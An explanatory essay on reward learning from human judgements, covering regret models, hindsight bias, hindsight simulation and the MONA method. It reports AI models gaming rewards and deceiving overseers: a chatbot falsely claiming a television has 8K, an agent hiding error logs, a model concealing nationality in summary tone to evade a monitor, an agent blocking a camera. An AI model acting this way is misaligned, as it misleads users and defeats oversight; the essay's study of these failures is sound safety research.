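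Whether stated regret is accurate depends on the context. Someone who opens a present in front of a beloved relative will probably say she likes it even if she doesn't. The AI therefore needs an account of when to believe her, and if that account is complicated, the AI can no longer use simplicity to tell sensible explanations from strange ones. Armstrong suggests asking people whether the regret in a given situation is likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of it in the brain and body. But people can also be wrong or dishonest when they answer questions about regret, so the AI has to assume that those answers are accurate instead. Someone who regrets every choice gives the AI no information. Armstrong also warns that without other assumptions to balance the one about regret, the AI might simply minimize regret. It could do that by keeping people from finding out what they missed.

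Regret also involves a comparison with something that didn't happen. In *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’*, Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg describe three components of regret: the actual outcome, a sense of responsibility for it, and a better outcome that another choice would have brought. The person has to imagine the better outcome, and when she knows little about the alternatives, she may imagine it wrongly.

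The researchers study this with a game in which players repeatedly pick fruit from one of three trees, which give ripe fruit 70%, 50% and 20% of the time. Players see only the fruit they pick. In one of the researchers' models of regret, a player who picks a rotten fruit imagines that the other two trees would have given ripe ones. If she starts with an estimate of 50% for each tree and gives imagined fruit half the weight of real fruit, one rotten fruit raises her estimate for both of the others to 60%, although she has learned nothing about them.

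Petrova and colleagues found that people performed worse when asked about regret early in the game than when asked later or not at all. So an AI should probably give more weight to regret about alternatives the person has tried. It should also be careful about how often it asks, because a beginner who has to judge every choice in hindsight may learn more slowly.

### Confusing a good position with a good outcome

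An afternoon of writing tests has a low reward because it is dull, but it leaves the programmer in a position of high value. If the AI asks how likely she is to pass the review, her answer concerns only her position. But her answer about which of two afternoons went better may reflect both the dullness and the position, and the AI has to decide how much each affected it.

Developers face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common version, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their answers. The algorithm usually models people as more likely to prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. If the two sums are R₁ and R₂, the modelled probability of preferring the first is 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

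Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead. Here regret is a number that measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a stretch is

V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the value of a situation if the best possible policy takes over from there. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened to it so far. The second has the lower regret, and most people would prefer what it did.

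The regret of a single action is its advantage with the sign reversed, except that regret compares the action with the best policy rather than the person's own. If we hold what happens after this decision fixed, the programmer's best option is to write tests, so fixing faults has a regret of 20 points and switching off the error messages has a regret of 50. These match the gaps between the true advantages in the table. Over many steps, it matters more which policy we compare with, because the best policy would follow a good start with more good moves and the programmer might not.

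Knox and colleagues prove that if people's preferences follow regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If preferences follow partial return, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The risk is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. In both cases, someone who compares results will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. If her answers contain no random error, the AI can't tell from them which prize she has in mind.

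Comparing the partial returns of two equally long stretches also can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because it adds the same total to both. But the constant can change which behaviour is best. If a robot loses 1 point for each step on the way to its goal, it does best by hurrying. If we add 2 to every reward, it gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving.

The researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. The partial return model had a prediction error of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, where lower is better and an uninformed guess scores 0.69. These scores correspond roughly to giving people's actual answers probabilities of 54% and 57%. Both models produced a good driver with enough data, but the regret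 model needed fewer answers.

These theorems and results favour the regret model, but the model assumes that people can recognize the best course of action when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less true where people have less expertise. It isn't true of the programmer, who underrates tests. Her reports require less of her, because she only has to judge how her own project is going.

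*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up from 2023, considers an AI that assumes people judge by partial return when they actually judge by regret. The AI ends up using the optimal advantage, meaning an action's advantage over the best policy, as a reward. If its estimates are exact, little goes wrong. The best action in each situation scores zero and every other action scores less, so the AI still prefers the best actions. This may partly explain why the partial-return assumption has worked well in practice despite describing people poorly.

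Mistaking value for reward can do far more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes this mistake as confusing instrumental goals, which are means to an end, with terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), define the AI's confused reward function, up to scaling and an added constant, as (1 − β)r + βV\*, where r is the true reward and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion.

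Both works use an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, with a reward of -1 for each step there, and then a final state with a large reward M, before returning to the ordinary state. Suppose M is 20 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps repeating this cycle averages a total reward of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

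Now suppose someone who knows that the intermediate state leads to the reward gives it a score of +1 instead of −1. Going round the cycle now scores 21 every 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state scores 1 per step. An agent that maximizes this score stays there permanently and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Van Roy states a theorem that extends this to any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, if M is large enough and the ordinary state is slow enough to leave. The theorem concerns only this example, which the researchers designed to be sensitive to the error, so it doesn't show how often the error does this much harm elsewhere.

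Van Roy gives one case from a real experiment. Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained an AI to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, partly from people's comparisons of short clips. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the AI climbed to the top and stopped. People had presumably preferred clips in which it got closer to the key, and the algorithm learned from their answers to reward being at the top of the ladder.

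One remedy is to score each clip by its rewards plus the value of the situation it ends in, and to learn reward and value as separate functions. The AI can then attribute the ladder's appeal to what comes after it. Marklund and Van Roy introduced this method in 2024 and call the combined score the bootstrapped return.

An AI can safely use advantage as a reward, but not value, because advantage measures a change in value. Suppose the AI scores each step as the reward plus the new value minus the old value, where value is the reward the programmer can expect from then on if she carries on alone. When the AI adds up the scores for a whole task, every value between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. This leaves the total reward minus the value at the start, which on average equals how much better the task went than it would have gone without the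 AI.

If an AI earned points for how hopeful she was each hour, it would do best to make her hopeful early and never finish. It would gain nothing from the delay if it earned points for changes in her hopes instead. Any points it gained by raising false hopes during the task would also cancel out, provided the last entry was the actual result of the review and not another report.

### Luck and delay

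Even an accurate report of her prospects partly reflects luck. If she writes tests and they catch a serious fault on the first day, her report may jump by 30 points, although the advantage of writing tests is 16.3. The difference is luck, which averages out to zero over many occasions. Similarly, a lottery winner is much better off after buying a ticket, but an AI that had watched every buyer would see that buyers end up worse off on average.

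Reports help here because they leave out the luck that comes later. If the AI learned about tests only from whether programs passed the review, it would need about 84 projects to get the typical error down to 5 points, because each result is either a pass or a fail. If her reports after writing tests vary by about 10 points around 70%, four reports are enough. But if she takes an action only 1% of the time, collecting four reports on it takes about 400 decisions.

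For tasks with random results, Knox and colleagues' formula removes the effect of luck from regret. It does this by removing the difference between the value of the situation an action led to and the average value of all the situations it could have led to. The best action then has a regret of zero even when it turns out badly. But an AI can make this correction only if it knows what else might have happened and how likely it was.

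The AI also has to decide how long to wait before asking for a report. If it asks the programmer as soon as she has written the tests, she has seen none of their effects and may still say 46%, as she had expected. The apparent advantage is then −7.7, which would confirm her mistake. If it waits until Thursday, she has seen much more, but she has also done dozens of other things since Monday. The change in her report then combines the advantages of all those actions with four days of luck. Developers who train language models on delayed feedback face a similar choice.

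Frequent reports make it easier to assign credit, because fewer actions fall between one report and the next. When effects take longer to appear, the AI can compare many weeks in which she did different things and estimate what each action contributed, as in a regression. This works poorly if she always does the same things together. Some consequences also stay hidden for the whole period. Failing to make a backup looks harmless until a disk fails, so her reports may not reflect the risk for years.

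### What knowing the result does to her judgement

People's judgements also change once they know how things turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and give probabilities for four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Others read that the British had won before judging how likely each outcome had been, and they gave a British victory about 57%. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

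An AI can avoid much of this problem by keeping the original reports. If it asks the programmer on Friday how much the tests improved her prospects, she may remember being confident all along. Suppose she reported 53.7% before writing them but now remembers reporting 65%. An improvement of 16.3 points will seem to her like one of 5. The AI should subtract the estimate she gave at the time from the one she gives now, and never ask her to reconstruct the earlier one.

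Outcome bias affects how good people think a decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles along with their results. In one case, a physician recommends a heart operation that relieves pain and extends life but kills 8% of patients. The students had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the result should not have affected their ratings. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it turned out well, and they were more willing to let that decision maker choose for them. Students who were asked whether results should count said they should not.

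An AI can partly solve this problem by asking about the person's prospects instead of whether the decision was good. A patient who has just survived the operation can correctly report that his prospects have improved, even though his survival doesn't prove that the decision was good. The AI can accept his report and average it with reports from other cases. It still needs enough cases to include bad results. If the death rate is 8%, there is a 43% chance that ten operations include no deaths, and an AI that had seen only those ten would underestimate the risk.

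Another approach is to change how people make the judgement. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) used the delivery game again to try to get people to judge either by immediate reward, as the partial-return model assumes, or by regret. Some participants saw the relevant score for each stretch of driving, and some learned to calculate it. For others, the researchers changed only the wording of the question. To encourage judging by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of the ordinary "Which path do you prefer?"

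| What the researchers did | People per group | Significant shift towards immediate reward | Significant shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed people the score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |
| Reworded the question in a game with random events | 10 | Not tested | No |

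Showing people the score works but isn't practical, because researchers have to know the true reward function to calculate it. Training people worked within one game, but training them to judge by regret didn't carry over beyond that game. This may be because calculating regret tired them out, and because they already judged more by regret than by immediate reward, which left less room for change.

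The game with random events is the best test of outcome bias, because only there can a good decision lead to a bad result. When the van entered a tunnel, it came out of another one at random, sometimes where a sheep was standing. Asking about decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did produce one, although the researchers had meant it to make people judge by where the van ended up. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives little reason to think that an AI can remove outcome bias just by asking about the quality of the decision.

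Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both comparisons of results and comparisons of decisions. An AI can learn from the first that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from the second that buying the ticket was a mistake.

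## Training on judgements made before and after the outcome

Developers can ask people to judge an AI's action before or after its outcome is known. A judgement made beforehand is partly a forecast, so an AI trained on it may learn to make the forecast more hopeful without improving the outcome. Judging afterwards avoids this, but it can reward an AI for reaching a good result by means the person would never have approved.

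An AI that maximized the programmer's later reports would switch off the error messages. One that maximized her earlier forecasts would always fix faults as they appear. This would give her a 50% chance of passing the review, slightly lower than if she worked alone.

### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

In ordinary RLHF, evaluators usually rate a chatbot's answers right after reading them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say that such a rating measures foresight value, the result a person expects given what she believes after the conversation. The chatbot helps to form those beliefs, so it can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. Liang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to see what happens next before they rate the answers. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a language model to simulate the consequences, because exposing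 people to real ones would be costly and sometimes unethical. The final version of the paper appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

For a shopping chatbot, the procedure runs as follows.

1. A language model plays a customer who asks a shop's chatbot about three products, then buys one or leaves.
2. A world model, which is a model that predicts consequences, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needed.
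3. The customer does the same at a second shop. Knowing both results, she says which chatbot served her better.
4. The developers collect 10,000 of these comparisons and train the chatbot to give the kind of answers she preferred.

Each product had a price and eight features. The chatbot could see which features a product had, which it lacked and which the listing left unspecified, but the customer had to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's actual outcome using a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails her requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

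The researchers tried two common training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate model to predict the customer's preferences, then reinforces answers that this model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to make the preferred answers more likely, without training a separate model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a small language model.

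| Training method | What the evaluator knew | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | The simulated result as well | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | The simulated result as well | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | A result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, it told a customer who needed 8K resolution that a $1,010 television had it, although the listing gave no resolution. A chatbot trained with simulated results recommended the cheapest television that definitely had 8K, at $1,438. Customers' utility with this second chatbot was still only 0.18, where the maximum is 1.

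These customers were language models, so Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with 200 people. Each person had a requirement for a product, consulted one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

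| How developers trained the chatbot | Rating before the result (1 to 5) | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With simulated results | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before people knew the result, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, and their ratings of the first chatbot had no significant correlation with how well they had done. Hindsight bias is less of a concern here than in other judgements made after the outcome, because participants only said how satisfied they were, not how predictable the result had been. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios, all of the kind the chatbots were trained on. It also gave people the true product details, so it tested the finished chatbots and not the simulation.

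A separate study provides some evidence that the simulated customer was realistic. Thirty people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios. The language model's preference matched the majority's in every scenario, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time.

### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated results help even when they are partly wrong, because the errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. The developers can give the world model only the purchase, without the conversation. If the chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she may believe it, but the claim can't affect the simulated result for the television she bought.

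Suppose the simulation judges a product's suitability correctly only 70% of the time, and the chatbot scores 1 when the simulation judges the product suitable and −1 when it judges it unsuitable. Recommending a suitable product then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and recommending an unsuitable one scores −0.4. The difference is 0.8, compared with 2 for a perfect simulation, but the chatbot still scores higher by recommending suitable products. If the simulation were right only half the time, the difference would disappear and the chatbot would learn nothing about suitability.

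Even if the simulation's errors are independent of the conversation, they must not make worse choices look better than good ones. The chatbot can't alter the forecast for a given purchase, but it can influence which purchase the customer makes. If the simulation always predicts that cheap televisions have 8K resolution, the chatbot is rewarded for steering customers towards them. Similarly, if a simulation assumed that any program without error messages worked, it would reward an AI for persuading the programmer to switch the messages off.

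The evaluator still sees the conversation, so she rates the service on both the simulated result and her memory of how the chatbot treated her. This means that the chatbot can still raise her rating somewhat by flattering her.

The paper's theorem is about how far into the future the evaluator has to see. If the best and worst rewards at any step differ by D, ignoring everything after N steps changes the estimated difference between two courses of action by at most γᴺ⁺¹D/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and D at 1, the two courses of action can differ by at most 10 in total. The maximum error is 9 when N is 0, and it falls below 0.5 once N reaches 28. The formula has no term for mistakes in the simulation, so the theorem doesn't support the claim about inaccurate simulations.

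The best evidence for that claim is in the last row of the first table. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own smaller, less accurate one, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the simulation mostly involved determining whether a product met a stated requirement, which is much easier than predicting how a business plan or a medical treatment will turn out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with several stages may need more elaborate simulations.

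### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

In one failure the researchers report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with simulated results told her that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model, and it met her requirement. The simulated result covered only what she had bought, so it gave her no reason to rate the chatbot lower.

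Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already analysed this kind of problem. In their example, an AI installs software and can discard error messages before the evaluator sees them. An evaluator who sees an empty log doesn't know whether the AI did nothing or hid a failure.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5. If the evaluator sees an empty log and thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failed installation, she values what it did at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. An AI whose installation has failed therefore gains 4 points by hiding the error. It gains these points even though the evaluator allows for hidden failures, because she can't tell when one has happened.

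Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF in this setting maximizes how good the AI's behaviour looks to the evaluator. They assume that each situation always looks the same to her, and that she chooses between courses of action by the value she expects from what she can see, with some random error. If the resulting policy is worse than the best one, it must show what the paper calls deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that the policy makes people overestimate its performance more than they would have under the best policy. Overjustification means that it gives up some real performance to stop people underestimating it, for example by filling its output with needlessly detailed logs to show that it has been working.

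The training program could correct for this if it had an accurate model of what the evaluator could see and what she would conclude from it. Her comparisons would then sometimes be enough to recover what she wants, but in other cases an ambiguity would remain however many she made. If she always treats an empty log as an 80:20 mixture of two possibilities, the AI can learn only the average value of the mixture from her answers about empty logs. Unless other comparisons separate the two possibilities, it can't tell how much she would mind a hidden failure.

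This work was mainly theoretical, but Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 experiments, one by Denison and colleagues and one by Wen and colleagues, in which language models learned this kind of deceptive behaviour. Liang and colleagues then extended the concern from what evaluators can't see to what they can't predict. The dishwasher example shows that the two problems overlap, because an evaluator who sees some consequences may still miss the ones that matter.

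### Approving actions in advance

If an AI can influence which consequences the evaluator sees, waiting longer may give it more opportunity to do so, which is one reason to judge actions in advance. In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed agent", which would choose each action by estimating how highly a person, the overseer, would rate it if she considered it at length. The agent would take an action only if it expected the overseer to think it a good idea, rather than looking for the action that would lead to the best result.

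Christiano argued that an approval-directed agent would fail less severely than one with a fixed goal. If the overseer is tired and rates actions superficially, the approval-directed agent will probably do mediocre work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against her and hide it. An approval-directed agent can also correct its own design if she approves of the correction.

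The ratings have to show how much better one action is than another. Suppose the AI thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the AI drives across. If she instead rates the detour 0.9, driving across a safe bridge 1 and driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, driving across has an expected rating of about −9, so the AI takes the detour.

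Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind along similar lines. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, so an AI can learn to take an early step whose only use is to make a later test easier to pass. MONA gives each action credit only for the reward at that step, which is

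rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. So rᴬ is roughly a forecast of the action's advantage, which the overseer has to make without seeing what the action led to.

An AI trained with MONA can still learn long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for example by making an action sound better than it is. The shopping chatbot's false promises are mostly of this kind. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan's podcast that current RLHF is in a sense already MONA, because it usually trains on one response at a time. MONA would therefore not have made the shopping chatbot honest.

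### What MONA prevented in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial. Lindner gives the example of a test that only checks whether an empty list gives zero, which a program can pass by always returning zero. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

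Filan asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests, since they were correct too. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave slightly higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not tried a scorer that assessed only correctness. MONA may therefore need an overseer who at least slightly prefers the better plan, even if she can't say what is wrong with the other one.

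The second environment involved loan applications. The model first summarized an application, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one case, the model described identical finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Its decisions were more accurate than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the form. With MONA, accuracy was close to the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect it.

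The monitor contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in the tone. The model apparently tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but the agent could score with both boxes by using one to block the camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but an agent trained with MONA did not. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to finish the task, but it could still do so without blocking the camera over a range of planning lengths.

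All three were deliberately simple. Lindner said in the interview that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but did not achieve them, partly because language models were harder to train on multi-step tasks when the project began.

### How much approval should depend on results

Farquhar and colleagues responded to hindsight simulation with another version of the loan experiment. They let a fixed copy of the decision-making model complete each case and used the result as approval for the summary. The model that wrote the summaries soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summaries again. It could still influence the fixed copy this way, even though it couldn't coordinate with its own future decisions.

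They describe a range of ways to produce approval, running from the safest to ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | She rejects good plans that she can't follow |
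| A better predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it depends on a trick |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result counts | The AI may nudge her into completing a trick for it |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | The AI can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
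| The AI finishes the task in reality, and the result counts | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Hindsight simulation is closest to having the overseer finish the task in a simulator, because the simulated customer decides what to buy after the conversation. Expert forecasts from a prediction market can lead the overseer to reward a trick. If traders notice that a summary secretly reveals nationality, they will correctly predict an accurate decision, and the overseer will approve the summary. Filan concluded that the worst overseer may be one with intermediate knowledge, who can foresee the good result but not the trick behind it. Someone who doesn't foresee the result won't reward the trick, and neither will someone who sees how it works. Lindner thought this combination was unlikely when a person makes the forecast, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

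The two papers recommend different things partly because their tasks differ. In the shop, the result was a good measure of what the customer wanted, and her forecast was easy to corrupt. In the loan and camera tasks, the measured result was faulty, so an AI could score well by doing something the developers didn't want. Hindsight is likely to help in tasks like the shop and to cause problems in tasks like the other two. A developer who can't tell which kind of task they have gets little guidance from either set of experiments.

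### The cost of relying on foresight

An AI that needs approval in advance won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, because human overseers would not have seen its value in time to approve it.

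However, the overseer doesn't have to think of the plan herself. Lindner said he often recognizes excellent research proposals that he would never have come up with, so training on his approval might produce a better researcher than he is. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought even move 37 was less of an obstacle than it seems, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Some of the new opening moves that programs have found make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements to see how far it could surpass the amateur, which would directly measure how much this kind of training limits performance.

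Suppose rᴬ is the true value of the next situation if an expert takes over from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI that maximizes rᴵ + rᴬ then does at least as well as the expert from every situation. This guarantee doesn't cover an AI that follows the programmer's forecasts, because those forecasts wrongly favour fixing faults over writing tests.

Developers can let the AI plan several steps ahead, which usually improves performance but allows longer tricks. Planning further ahead can also lower performance. In one example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, because developers could still expect to detect and correct most tricks. They meant it for later systems whose behaviour people could no longer check.

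### Whether approval can guide a very capable AI

In 2026, Byrnes returned to approval-directed agents and explained their appeal with an argument he credits to Demski. An AI that seeks a high future rating may deceive or brainwash the person rating it. If the AI instead judges its plans by what she thinks of them now, a plan to brainwash her gets a low rating because she objects to it.

He sees two difficulties with building one. The first is that a person can't inspect all of an AI's plans. Even a human considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and the AI's plans may be in terms nobody else understands. The AI would have to consult a learned imitation of the overseer, which may differ from her in ways that matter. The second is that if the AI is inventing a new technology, an imitation of today's overseer isn't competent to judge ideas she has never heard of.

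Christiano proposed to address the second difficulty by improving the overseer and the AI together in small steps, with the AI helping her to judge each more capable version. Byrnes doesn't think the training methods Christiano proposed for this would work well enough. MONA eases the first difficulty a little, because it needs the overseer's approval only during training, when she can take as long as she likes. It accepts the second difficulty in exchange for safety.

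Byrnes still thinks the idea may be worth saving, because people sometimes act this way. Someone who admires an honest friend may take pride in being honest, and won't trick the friend into thinking she is honest even if she could get away with it. She rejects that plan because she knows the friend would be appalled by it.

A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that people show how to overcome the limit on competence, arguing that the most gifted people often choose mathematics, where others can check their work, over philosophy or long-term strategy, where good work is harder to recognize. Byrnes replied that he was interested in what some people sometimes do, since that is enough to show what a brain can do. The commenter also asked what would correct an imagined overseer whose approval had drifted away from what is good. Byrnes says he has no plan for building such an AI, only an example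 to learn from.

Past results could provide some of that correction for the programmer. If she looked back at how often her projects passed after she wrote tests, she might raise her forecast for tests from 46% to 70%, and an AI that followed her forecasts would then write tests. The AI would not be rewarded for the outcomes of its actions, so it would have no reason to manipulate those outcomes. But she would have to use the results of the reviews rather than her later reports, which are wrong about the error messages.

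## Why the AI may predict outcomes better than the person

The programmer could correct her forecast for tests by reviewing her old projects, but few people keep the records needed to do this. An AI that works alongside her already has them. Byrnes imagines it watching her choose an action, predicting that she will regret it, and soon turning out to be right. That is a prediction about her opinion, but the AI also needs to predict whether the program will pass its review, and it can be good at one kind of prediction and bad at the other.

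### Predicting the result and predicting her opinion of it

The AI learns from past reviews to predict results, and from her past reports to predict her opinions. When she fixes faults or writes tests, the two predictions agree, because her later reports are accurate. They differ when she switches off the error messages. Beforehand, she gives the program a 26% chance of working, close to the true 20%. She would presumably expect to give a similar figure afterwards, but she will say 95%.

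The table below compares her with two AIs. One has learned to predict her reports perfectly and treats them as the truth about the program. The other has learned the true chances from the reviews and assumes she will see them correctly. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, with each action weighted by how often she takes it.

| Forecaster | Typical error about the chance of passing (points) | Typical error about her later report (points) |
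|---|---|---|
| The programmer | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| AI that has learned her reports | 7.5 | 0 |
| AI that has learned the results of reviews | 0 | 7.5 |

Both AIs predict better than she does in both columns, but an AI's accuracy while she chooses the actions is little evidence of its accuracy once it chooses them itself. The first AI wrongly predicts a 95% chance of passing the review if the error messages are switched off. This hardly affects its average error, because she switches them off only 1% of the time. If the AI chose the actions, it would switch them off every time, and its typical error about the review would rise from 7.5 points to 75.

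### Learning from a longer record

Suppose she finishes one program a week and the AI records only what she did and whether the program passed. After 100 weeks, she has fixed faults in about 79 programs, half of which passed, and written tests for about 20, of which 14 passed. The pass rate is 20 percentage points higher when she wrote tests, but the typical error is about 12 points, so the difference could still be luck. After 137 programs, the difference is twice its typical error, which is roughly the usual standard for taking a difference seriously. The AI needs fewer programs if it also uses her reports.

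She has seen the same reviews as the AI, but she may never have counted the results. Even if she counted carefully, she could still learn slowly because she starts with an opinion. Suppose she holds her forecasts, 56% for fixing faults and 46% for tests, as firmly as if each came from 100 earlier programs. After 100 more programs, her estimate for tests rises to (46 + 14)/(100 + 20), or 50%, and her estimate for fixing faults falls to (56 + 39.5)/(100 + 79), or about 53%. She still prefers fixing faults, so she collects little evidence about tests. At this rate she needs about 184 programs, or three and a half years, to change her mind.

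An AI with no opinion about tests would learn to predict their results accurately sooner than the person, though an AI can also start with a wrong opinion, which would slow its learning too.

Developers can give an AI more forecasting practice than any person could get. According to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026), some companies test their forecasting AI on past events, showing it only the information available beforehand and comparing its forecast with what happened. They then change its instructions, wipe its memory and run the same question again. A person can't repeat a question this way because they would remember the outcome.

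### Using other people's experience

An AI that watches ten similar programmers collects 137 programs in 14 weeks. It can also learn about actions that one programmer seldom takes by watching others who take them often.

How much the AI should rely on other programmers' records depends on how much programmers differ. Suppose the true chance of passing after writing tests averages 70% across programmers and varies by about 10 points from one to another. If the AI has seen n of her programs with tests, a standard formula gives her record a weight of n/(n + 21) and the group's average the rest. After a year she has written tests for about ten programs, so her record gets a weight of about a third. If only five of the ten passed, the AI should put her chance at about 64%, compared with 50% from her record alone.

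If programmers differed by only 2 points, the 21 in the formula would become 525, and her own record would hardly matter for years. The AI also has to estimate how much programmers differ. If it underestimates how unusual she is, it will keep making predictions that suit the average programmer.

### Looking further ahead and seeing more

A choice among four actions at each of ten steps allows 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. A person considers only a handful of them. An AI with a model of the task can compare them all, but its errors accumulate with each step. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and one mistake makes the whole forecast wrong, its ten-step forecast is right only about 60% of the time.

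In a discussion of the 2021 proposal, Kosoy considered how a rational person could trust an agent smarter than herself. One possible answer is that the person is good at judging plans but bad at finding them. Kosoy preferred the answer that the person may be good at both, but the AI has access to observations and actions that she doesn't. Computation counts as a kind of observation here. A chess player who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the possible continuations has good reason to think it is a good move, even if she can't see why.

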